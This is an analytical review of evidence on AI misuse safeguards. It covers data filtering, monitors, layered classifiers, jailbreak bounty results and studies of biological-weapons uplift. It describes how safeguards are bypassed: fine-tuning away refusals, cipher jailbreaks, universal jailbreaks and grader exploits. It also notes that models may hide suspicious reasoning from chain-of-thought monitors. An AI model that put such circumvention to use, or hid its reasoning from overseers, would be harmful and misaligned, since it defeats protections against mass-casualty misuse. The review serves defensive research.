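Researchers have tried to build models that can be adapted for good purposes but resist harmful changes. One approach makes a model perform badly if someone alters its weights. Another splits a model so that the developer can release the safe part and hold back the rest, but this is inflexible and depends on access to the source data. The International AI Safety Report judged in January 2025 that methods to resist tampering were at an early stage and caused major losses in efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks.

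Later assessments are broadly similar. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls one method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), promising, but describes the field as early-stage and technically demanding. O'Brien and colleagues, however, left TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier studies had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent. For protections added after the main training, they report that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each a small adjustment of the weights), and often far fewer. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards such techniques as promising but hard to make robust.

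### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* instead explores keeping knowledge out of a model, which might work better if post-training can only hide it. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch and filtered biology out of the training text for some of them. One of the two lead researchers, Stephen Casper, also contributed to the 2025 report.

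The filter works in two stages. A program first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of documents do not, and these are kept. A small language model then checks the flagged documents and removes those that look risky. This second stage used less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every flagged document, which came to about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage.

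Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, or units of text. As a proxy for real weapons knowledge, the researchers used a public set of questions on related but harmless biology, and removed those that other models could answer without seeing the question itself. The filtered models did much worse on the remaining questions than the unfiltered one, scoring at the level of chance in one format. The researchers observed no loss of ability outside biology.

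They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid the rival protections, had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. This qualifies a claim in section 2.4, where Bengio lists limited training data among the safeguards that a person with the weights can circumvent. Such a person can still circumvent it, but doing so may take much more work.

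How much more is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. They expect the shortage of good material to be the greater obstacle. The proxy dataset and its test questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and a dataset of actually dangerous material might need scarcer expertise. But they did not study how much material an attacker would need, so this expectation is conjecture.

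Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that the user supplies. When the researchers gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text. The researchers think such a model may add little for someone who could have found and read the text without it. That argument is weaker for a user who can find a paper but cannot understand it.

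Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Studies that filtered out toxic or generally harmful text had poorer results, and some of their models became less resistant to certain attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering doesn't remove a tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, because it needs no special knowledge. Their models were small, worked only with text and were less capable than other open models of similar size. Their result may not hold for a model a hundred times larger, which may be able to infer what was left out of its training text.

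Casper put the result more strongly in the University of Oxford's announcement, saying the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper, which O'Brien and colleagues later published at the ICLR 2026 conference, shows only that filtering made one kind of knowledge much harder to restore with the attacks they tried. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their own training data, but by the time of the study none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the effect.

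### How long closed models stay ahead

The most capable models have generally been closed, so a dangerous ability will probably appear first in a model whose developer can still filter and monitor its use. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI and AISI of how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index of general capability and compares the best open-weight model on each day with earlier leading models. AISI made a similar comparison for hacking skills.

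| Who | What they compared | Period or model | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber capability | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber capability | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
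| Epoch AI | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates show no clear trend. The general gap widened slightly while AISI's cyber gap narrowed, and Epoch's latest cyber figure is at the upper end of AISI's range.

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models depend on how it is measured. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed one in at least 5 per cent of simulated comparisons, which is a generous standard. Requiring a higher score outright raises the average gap from four months to six. Epoch also thinks it may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models. AISI is concerned that it may slightly overstate the gap, because it made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models.

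A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. Two closed models had shown unusually large advances in April 2026. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances on the same schedule.

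The lag between closed and open-weight models limits what even perfect safeguards on closed models could achieve. Suppose a company releases a closed model in January that could help with serious cyberattacks, and nobody gets past its safeguards. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, attackers could have a comparable model between May and August. They could train away its refusals, and no one would be monitoring how they used it. Running it may take expensive hardware at first, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year.

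AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same help. Software companies can often issue a fix in that time, although their customers may be slow to install it. Preparing for a new biological threat could take far longer than seven months, so the delay offers less protection against such threats.

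## Filters, monitoring and layers of defence

A company that keeps its model's weights private can monitor how people use the model and step in when something looks wrong. Section 3.4.2 of the International AI Safety Report 2025 covers the safeguards that make this possible. Section 3.1 makes the case for defence in depth, in which these safeguards are only some of the layers.

### What monitors inspect and what they trigger

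In the simplest arrangement, a filter checks a user's message before it reaches the model. If the message looks like a request for help with a nerve agent, the filter can block it or send it to a person for review. Monitors can also check for misuse in other places.

| Place | What a monitor looks for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' inputs | Suspicious or unusual requests | Users can disguise what they want |
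| The model's internal computations | Patterns that accompany harmful behaviour | Researchers only partly understand them |
| The model's outputs | Dangerous or AI-generated content | Users can ask for answers in code, and simple edits can remove hidden marks |
| Hardware | How much computing someone uses, when and where | The research is at an early stage, and a well-resourced attacker might compromise the chips |

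In the Second Key Update, Bengio also discusses the chain of thought, the reasoning steps that some models write out before they answer. These steps can help explain why a model gave a harmful answer. However, if developers correct a model based on them, it may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and still produce the harmful answer.

Detection prevents harm only if it leads to action. The developer can block an answer, edit out the dangerous part or investigate the account. The developer can also limit in advance the damage an AI agent could do by running it in an isolated computing environment, away from the user's files.

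A person can approve each risky action, but this is expensive and far too slow for a chat service with millions of users. The reviewer may not know enough chemistry to recognise a dangerous answer, and people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much. Monitoring also raises privacy concerns because it usually involves inspecting what users write. Each extra check adds cost and delay, and Bengio warns that safety measures may conflict with a company's business incentives.

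### What "moderately skilled users" can do

The International AI Safety Report 2025 states that "moderately skilled users can often circumvent these safeguards" in the key information box at the start of section 3.4.2. Neither the box nor the body text defines moderate skill or gives a success rate for getting past a filter. "These safeguards" covers several kinds of tool, as the preceding sentence is about tools that detect AI-generated content, track a system's behaviour and identify worrying patterns.

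The clearest example of circumvention in the body of the report is the removal of watermarks, hidden patterns that mark a text or image as AI-generated. Software can detect an intact watermark almost perfectly, but simple changes can remove it. This is weak evidence about filters for dangerous requests, because removing the watermark from a fake photograph doesn't give anyone help with a weapon. On those filters, Bengio notes that users sometimes trick a model into answering in a cipher, but he gives this as an example of something monitors might catch, since such text looks nothing like ordinary writing.

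Bengio also calls many of these techniques simple and effective in typical use, but lists their vulnerability to deliberate circumvention as a gap in the evidence, so it is hard to say how often they are circumvented. The statement is best read as meaning that ways round these tools exist and do not require rare expertise. It does not establish that most attempts succeed, or that the same users could defeat several safeguards together.

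### How layers combine

Defence in depth is common in nuclear safety and in the control of infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time, but together they reduce infections substantially. People often compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. Bengio describes the layers as "independent and overlapping", and the benefit depends heavily on their independence.

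Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1 per cent of attacks (10 per cent of 10 per cent) get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and 10 per cent get through. In general, the share that gets through is 10 per cent multiplied by the chance that the second filter misses an attack the first has missed. A developer who tests each filter separately therefore cannot know how well they will work together.

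Two filters may fail together because they learned from the same examples, or because an attacker designed a message to beat both. Bengio cites research showing that even several layers can be vulnerable to sophisticated attacks that target each layer. False alarms also add up. Two filters that each wrongly refuse 1 per cent of harmless requests will together refuse up to 2 per cent.

Some of the layers in section 3.1 work outside the conversation with a chatbot. Developers can keep certain DNA sequences out of the training data, and governments or suppliers can control the equipment and reagents an attack would need. These layers are less likely to fail along with a chatbot's filters, because a prompt that gets past the filters does not affect a supplier's controls on restricted chemicals. Bengio adds that defence in depth suits accidents, malfunctions and malicious use better than systemic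 risks, and is unlikely to manage systemic risks on its own.

### Learning from the first attack

On monitoring, Section 3.4.1 cites a study in which a system defended itself against a kind of attack with more than 95 per cent success after seeing a single example of it. The idea is to accept that some new jailbreaks will work, notice them quickly and block others like them.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six known types of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each guarded by an input filter. They gave the defence one successful example of each type, and a language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per type with different harmful requests. They compared five ways of using this material, and retraining the filter on the imitations together with harmless messages worked best.

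The retrained filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same types by an average of 99.6 per cent, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6 per cent. These are relative reductions, so an altered attack that had worked 50 times in 100 would work about three times in 100 afterwards. Retraining without the imitations left an average success rate of 12 per cent across both groups of attacks, compared with about 1.3 per cent when the filter had all 1,000 imitations. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly.

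Bengio's figure therefore fits attacks of the same type, but the result for altered attacks fell just short of it. An automated judge identified the successful jailbreaks, so the study did not test the hardest part, which is whether a company would notice them among millions of ordinary conversations. The researchers also chose the altered versions themselves, so no attacker responded to the new filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the defence worked might design an attack to get around it.

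The approach also allows the first attack to succeed. That may be tolerable if an attacker needs weeks of help, because the company then has time to fix the weakness, but not if a single answer could cause serious harm. Anthropic employed some of the researchers and helped fund the lead researcher. The 2025 report cites the study without the asterisk that marks company research.

In the same passage, Bengio writes that requiring live monitoring, response and adversarial training on potentially dangerous systems is "critical for decreasing the damage of AI misuse". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the report recommends no policies, because "requiring" suggests a rule imposed on companies from outside rather than monitoring they choose to do. Bengio also acknowledges in that sentence that research on these measures is preliminary, so the recommendation is firmer than the evidence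 for it.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Better evidence on filters appeared soon after the cut-off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic developed against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It might allow questions about common medicines but forbid questions about purifying restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate examples of both, then trained two classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, on those examples. One classifier checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

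Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the great majority of dangerous questions in a subject. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

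Sharma and colleagues think these results exaggerate how much dangerous information leaked, because the most successful participants mainly exploited the automated grading, for example with very long answers that happened to contain the right terms. The results may also understate what attackers could achieve, because participants were paid once they reached half the full detail and so had less reason to look for anything stronger. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged its answer, which shows that a good classifier also needs software that acts on its flags promptly.

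The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The researchers then built a version focused on chemical weapons that needed less computation than the prototype. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7 per cent to computing use, and in automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. When the paper appeared, this version had faced only automated attacks. The thousands of hours of human attack that produced no universal jailbreak were against the prototype, which refused 44 per cent of traffic.

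The paper also reports a rare measurement of how well layers of defence work together. The researchers randomly sampled prompts from the human attacks and replayed them against different sets of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

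Even an unprotected model answered few of these prompts, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to disguise them. The output classifier stopped about three in four of the attacks that got past the first two layers. The experiment does not show how many attacks the output classifier would miss on its own, or therefore whether the classifiers fail independently.

Safeguards that sometimes fail could still be valuable against a task with many steps. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. They stress that this is only an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and an attacker might fill a gap from a textbook.

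### The public test and the next generation

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a chatbot protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page about the method, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the chatbot to answer eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had obtained answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

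This test was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally fix weaknesses and investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters. The result still supports the International AI Safety Report's judgement that safeguards can fail, but it also shows that breaking them can take many people several days.

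The same company found further weaknesses in its own system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which assesses each answer together with the user's question. An answer that looks innocent on its own may be recognisable as harmful when read alongside the question. They then reduced the computation needed by having a small classifier screen all traffic and a larger one check only what the small one flagged, which was about a tenth of the total.

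The researchers considered a weakness serious if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attackers' queries | Serious weaknesses | Queries per weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | about 113,000 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |

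The exchange classifier appears to be twice as robust as the previous generation, but attackers found so few weaknesses that the difference could easily be chance. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, and they found two. The two-stage result is based on more queries, although the payments and questions had changed by then.

The final system adds a check on the model's internal computations that takes very little computing power. The whole system needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. In a trial, it flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or about 500 conversations in a million, compared with 3,800 extra refusals per million for the version from early 2025. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

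However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that a more determined group finds.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less useful. When the team applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. A novice who got past the filters this way might receive worse instructions without realising it. This is only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could look for methods that weaken the model less.

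### How long it takes an expert

Nearly all of these measurements come from the company that built the filters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the systems of several developers and measures how long its experts need to defeat the safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

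AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also found that the time needed to discover one for biological misuse had risen about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives times of 10 minutes and 7 hours for this kind of comparison.

An increase from minutes to hours is an obstacle for someone who is merely curious, but seven hours is less than a day's work for an expert. These times also measure only how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Once someone has found a universal one, other people may be able to use it in minutes until the developer blocks it. The live monitoring that Bengio calls critical could therefore matter as much as the filter's initial strength.

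Safeguards improved unevenly. Davies reports that circumventing them took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. General capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, consistent with what Zou and colleagues found. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also notes that protection varies across companies.

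The 2025 judgement about moderately skilled users now needs to be qualified by subject and system. It remains plausible for open-weight models and for content that developers guard lightly. For the best-protected closed systems, and for biological misuse in particular, later tests show that skilled people can get through with hours of effort, but not that moderately skilled people often do.

Bengio's Second Key Update of November 2025 concludes that layered safeguards can offer much stronger protection than single ones, but that sophisticated attackers can still circumvent them, developers apply them inconsistently, and their overall effectiveness remains uncertain. One reason for this uncertainty is that researchers have few shared measures. For example, Anthropic counted weaknesses per thousand queries and AISI counted experts' hours, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

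In August 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review of safeguards against extreme misuse by non-state actors. The review identifies five practices: filtering training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, access control and testing before release. Unlike the other four, testing does not stop attacks directly, but its results help a developer decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it.

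## The evidence on biological and chemical weapons

Developers have applied some of their strongest safeguards to biology and chemistry, and AISI's experts needed hours to get past those on one recent model. How much these safeguards matter depends on how much the model could help someone who got past them. Section 2.1.4 of the International AI Safety Report 2025 reviews the evidence for biological and chemical weapons. It gives less attention to nuclear and radiological weapons because the materials for those are much harder to obtain.

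The International AI Safety Report 2025 concludes that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts, but that its real-world effect remained unclear. A novice here is typically someone with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject, and an expert someone with a PhD or more. An expert may lack only time or a particular piece of information, while a novice must also learn laboratory skills, which are harder to pick up from text.

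### Early studies that found no clear gain

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 60 to 75 per cent of questions relevant to biological weapons, according to section 2.1.4. But a model can do well on such questions and still be no more useful than a search engine. The section cites three sources in which plans made with the help of various models were not significantly better than plans made with the internet alone. Two of the three are marked as company research, including Meta's report on Llama 3.

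RAND, a US research organisation, had 15 teams play attackers planning a biological attack, an exercise described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The main comparison divided 12 three-person teams among four scenarios, involving attackers such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist group. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Three more teams, all with a chatbot, had different backgrounds so that RAND could look at whether prior knowledge changed how much the chatbot helped. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. The briefing pack included advice on jailbreaking.

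Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored every plan from 1 to 9 on biological feasibility and on operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack must be feasible in both respects. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

*RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. Teams with the first chatbot scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chatbot had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

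The exercise had four teams in each group, so it could easily have missed a real effect. If RAND's test was an ordinary comparison of averages, a difference of 0.12 points with a p-value of 0.87 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −1.3 to +1.6 points. The data are therefore compatible with the chatbot making plans noticeably better or making them worse. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between team members probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot.

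The key findings of the researchers' report suggest only that language models do not "substantially" increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that on publication the researchers concluded that the models do not increase this risk, which goes further than the exercise can support. The key findings also state that the study did not measure how far the models of summer 2023 fell short of what an attacker would need, so it gave no indication of how soon the result might change.

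OpenAI had also run a test that included novices, which section 2.1.4 does not discuss. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer written questions about biological threats with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a special version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Novices scored 20 to 30 per cent with the internet and 50 to 70 per cent with the model, according to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a critique from autumn 2024 by an employee of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Experts with the internet scored 30 to 50 per cent. OpenAI still rated GPT-4o's risk in this area as low. The early evidence was therefore less uniform than the 2025 report suggests, at least for written answers.

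### What OpenAI measured in o1

The newer evidence in section 2.1.4 comes mainly from o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. Bengio reports that o1's plans beat those of experts with a PhD 72 per cent of the time, that evaluators preferred its laboratory instructions 80 per cent of the time, and that accuracy in spotting errors in laboratory plans rose from 57 to 73 per cent. These figures all come from OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, published the same month. They cover two models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, and some are for versions that OpenAI never released.

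Forty-four biologists compared pairs of answers to long questions about biological threats, one by a model and one by a human expert. They judged which answer was more accurate, easier to understand and easier to carry out in a laboratory. A score of 50 per cent would mean that the model and the expert did equally well. The human answers were fairly strong, because OpenAI drew each one from the three best that experts with internet access had given in an earlier test.

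The table gives the scores behind Bengio's figures. "Untrained" means the model had not received the public version's additional safety training, including training to refuse.

| Test (scores in %) | GPT-4o | o1-preview, untrained | o1-preview, safety-trained | o1-mini, untrained | o1-mini, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer more accurate than the expert's | 51.5 | 72.4 | – | 67.4 | – |
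| Answer easier to carry out | 54.1 | 74.3 | – | 79.6 | – |
| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols | 57.4 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 |

The 72 per cent for accuracy is o1-preview's score and the 80 per cent for ease of execution is o1-mini's, so neither model achieved both. Section 2.1.4 also gives the earlier score for laboratory instructions as 55 per cent for "GPT-4", but the card gives 54 per cent for GPT-4o.

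Both figures, 72 and 80 per cent, come from models without safety training. OpenAI gave no overall score for the safety-trained versions because they consistently refused to answer questions about some stages of the process. The figures therefore indicate what the models knew, and a user of the public product would have had to get past the refusals to obtain the same answers. Section 2.1.4 does not mention this condition.

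The rise from 57 to 73 per cent is different, because o1-preview scored 73 per cent with its safety training in place. The test used multiple-choice questions about errors in ordinary published protocols. A chatbot has no reason to refuse such questions, and the version without safety training scored almost the same. Any user could get this kind of help without a jailbreak. The final version of o1-preview reached 81 per cent.

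Bengio also writes that o1 supplied details that expert evaluators could not find online. In that test, six biologists used the untrained o1-preview for a week. All six found that it sped up their searches, but only two said it helped significantly in providing information they would not have found on the internet. The biologists also noted that it invented citations and had trouble with details in very long protocols.

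A chart in section 2.1.4 shows a larger jump, from 15 to 80 per cent, on questions about releasing a biological weapon. These too were written questions, and OpenAI used o1-preview itself, in a version without safety training, to grade the answers after checking its grading against a biosecurity expert's. Bengio rightly cautions that it is unclear how well such tests capture the practical difficulties. The system card's threat tests in September also covered only biological weapons, so they cannot support the section's broader statement that models improve on experts' plans for chemical weapons too.

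### The move from low to medium risk

OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini as medium risk for biological threats, after rating GPT-4o as low risk. Its scale at the time had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. A model reached medium if it gave existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reached high if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course in biology. OpenAI could release a medium-risk model, but could release a high-risk one only after safeguards reduced the risk to medium.

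As a precaution, the company's safety advisers gave the same medium rating to the models with and without safety training. A successful jailbreak would therefore not by itself be a reason to raise the rating.

Whether o1 should have counted as high risk depended on how much it could help novices. OpenAI stated that the models could not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills the models cannot replace. It had begun developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released o1-preview without results from them and relied on written tests.

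*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* explains when a written test could support the claim that a model would be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. The test has to be clearly easier than providing that help, and the model has to fail it clearly. For instance, a model that cannot correct an error in a textbook procedure is unlikely to be much use to a novice doing laboratory work. A good score on such a test doesn't show whether the model could help a novice, since it might still fail at the harder, practical task.

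The o1 results mostly did not meet these conditions. On the test of errors in protocols, o1-preview's final score was 81 per cent, about the same as the 79 per cent human experts had achieved with a search engine. OpenAI published no expert score for the test of practical knowledge. On a test of planning DNA experiments, the model scored 39 per cent and experts scored 60 per cent, but the questions were hard enough that a model could fail them and still help a beginner. The critique concludes that the tests did not show whether o1-preview met the definition of high risk. Its author discloses that Open Philanthropy had funded two of the three tests.

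OpenAI filled part of this gap when it released the full o1, but its *o1 System Card* (2024) is dated 5 December, the day of the 2025 report's cut-off, so Bengio could not use it. On the practical-knowledge test, every model beat the median expert's 57 per cent, though none beat the 80 per cent that experts achieved by consensus. OpenAI also made the questions about protocols open-ended, so that the answers were harder to guess, and every model scored below the median expert's 42 per cent. Because the models beat the median expert on only one of the two tests, the scores do not settle the question of novices.

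In another test in the December card, outside specialists tried 34 scenarios in which an untrained o1 might help someone design a new chemical or biological threat. They rated 22 as medium risk, 12 as low and none as high. The model summarised published literature well, but the specialists found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing threats that were both new and feasible. OpenAI kept the overall rating at medium and described its tests as a lower bound, because further training, better prompts or weeks of use might bring out abilities it had not seen.

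### Reservations in the 2025 report

Bengio emphasises that OpenAI had not assessed o1's usefulness to novices. Even with a good plan, a novice would still need materials, expertise and skilled physical work, and might fail at any step. Problems with mass production and delivery had caused failures even in state weapons programmes. At the time, nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with a chatbot's instructions, so the size of the risk was "an area of substantial debate". The models' instructions also often left out crucial safety information, so anyone following them might be hurt before completing anything.

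Studies were also difficult to compare because they differed in whom they counted as a novice. Some evaluations included any member of the public, others included only people with a degree in a particular field, and some did not define the term. A chatbot might help a biology graduate a good deal but barely help someone who had never taken a science course, and studies would report both results as uplift for novices.

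Governments and companies keep much of the most relevant evidence secret, including information about malicious actors, the obstacles they face and some assessments of AI models, so as not to help anyone overcome those obstacles. The most direct experiment would be to see whether people can make a weapon with a model's help, but the dangers and international treaties rule it out. Outside readers therefore have to rely on harmless substitutes for that experiment and on summaries by the companies that built the models. The risk could be larger or smaller than the public evidence suggests.

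According to the key information box, rapid progress on tests makes it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". This is a weaker claim than saying that such risks are likely. It means that earlier models' poor results on these tests had offered some reassurance, which was being lost as newer models did better.

### Safeguards for biological design tools

The passage on safeguards in Section 2.1.4 mainly concerns models trained on biological or chemical data, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Scientists use these tools to develop medicines, but a user with harmful aims might use them to develop something dangerous. The section contains little about whether users can get past a chatbot's refusals to obtain help with weapons.

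The filters that companies put around chatbots do not transfer easily to tools that design molecules. A developer can describe in words what a chatbot should not explain, but defining in advance which of many possible molecules are dangerous is much harder. The knowledge that makes a tool good at designing medicines is also largely what makes it risky, so blocking harmful results may block useful ones.

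Some developers of biological AI tools have left data on pathogens out of training or given access only to trusted partners. Bengio describes such efforts as rare and underdeveloped compared with those for language models. Many of these tools are open-weight, and scientists have already fine-tuned some of them, for beneficial purposes, on the viral data that the developers had left out. As a safeguard outside the model, many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. One study found that some of their screening software missed many sequences designed by AI, but that an update could catch about 97 per cent of them.

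For chatbots, the section gives evidence of what a model could contribute but almost none about how hard it is to obtain that contribution. For that, readers have to rely on section 3.4.1, whose examples of jailbreaks are not specific to biology.

### Precautions in 2025

Within months, developers responded to the uncertainty about novices by adding the safeguards noted in Bengio's First Key Update of October 2025. They could not rule out that their most advanced models would help novices make such weapons. The companies had not shown that the models gave this help, but they had lost confidence in the tests that were supposed to show they didn't. The critique of o1 had described this problem a year earlier.

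Companies did not treat every new model this way. One example is o3, the model in Bengio's note at the front of the 2025 report. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company's advisers judged that o3 stayed below the high threshold for biological and chemical capability under the company's revised framework.

Additional safeguards also do little for models that people can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests on versions of the company's two open-weight models that it had trained not to refuse. All of them seemed able to combine information on all five stages of creating a biological threat that the questions covered. Three Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, seemed able to do the same after testers used jailbreaks to overcome their refusals. A year earlier, o1-preview and o1-mini had done poorly on one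 of the five stages. The conditions were uneven because OpenAI's models could search the web and the Chinese ones could not, and the tests again used written questions.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Their conclusion differs greatly from that of RAND's earlier exercise with 2023 models, which may partly be due to the method. Brent and McKelvey argue from examples of what models can explain, while the earlier study compared people with and without a chatbot.

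### A trial in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that the 2025 report had found missing (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience, though about half had a background in the biological sciences. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

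Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using harmless substitutes, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them safety training and goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The AI group had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without safety classifiers, so the trial better reflects what a novice might gain after bypassing a company's filters than what an ordinary customer would get.

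The researchers had chosen the main measure in advance, which was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
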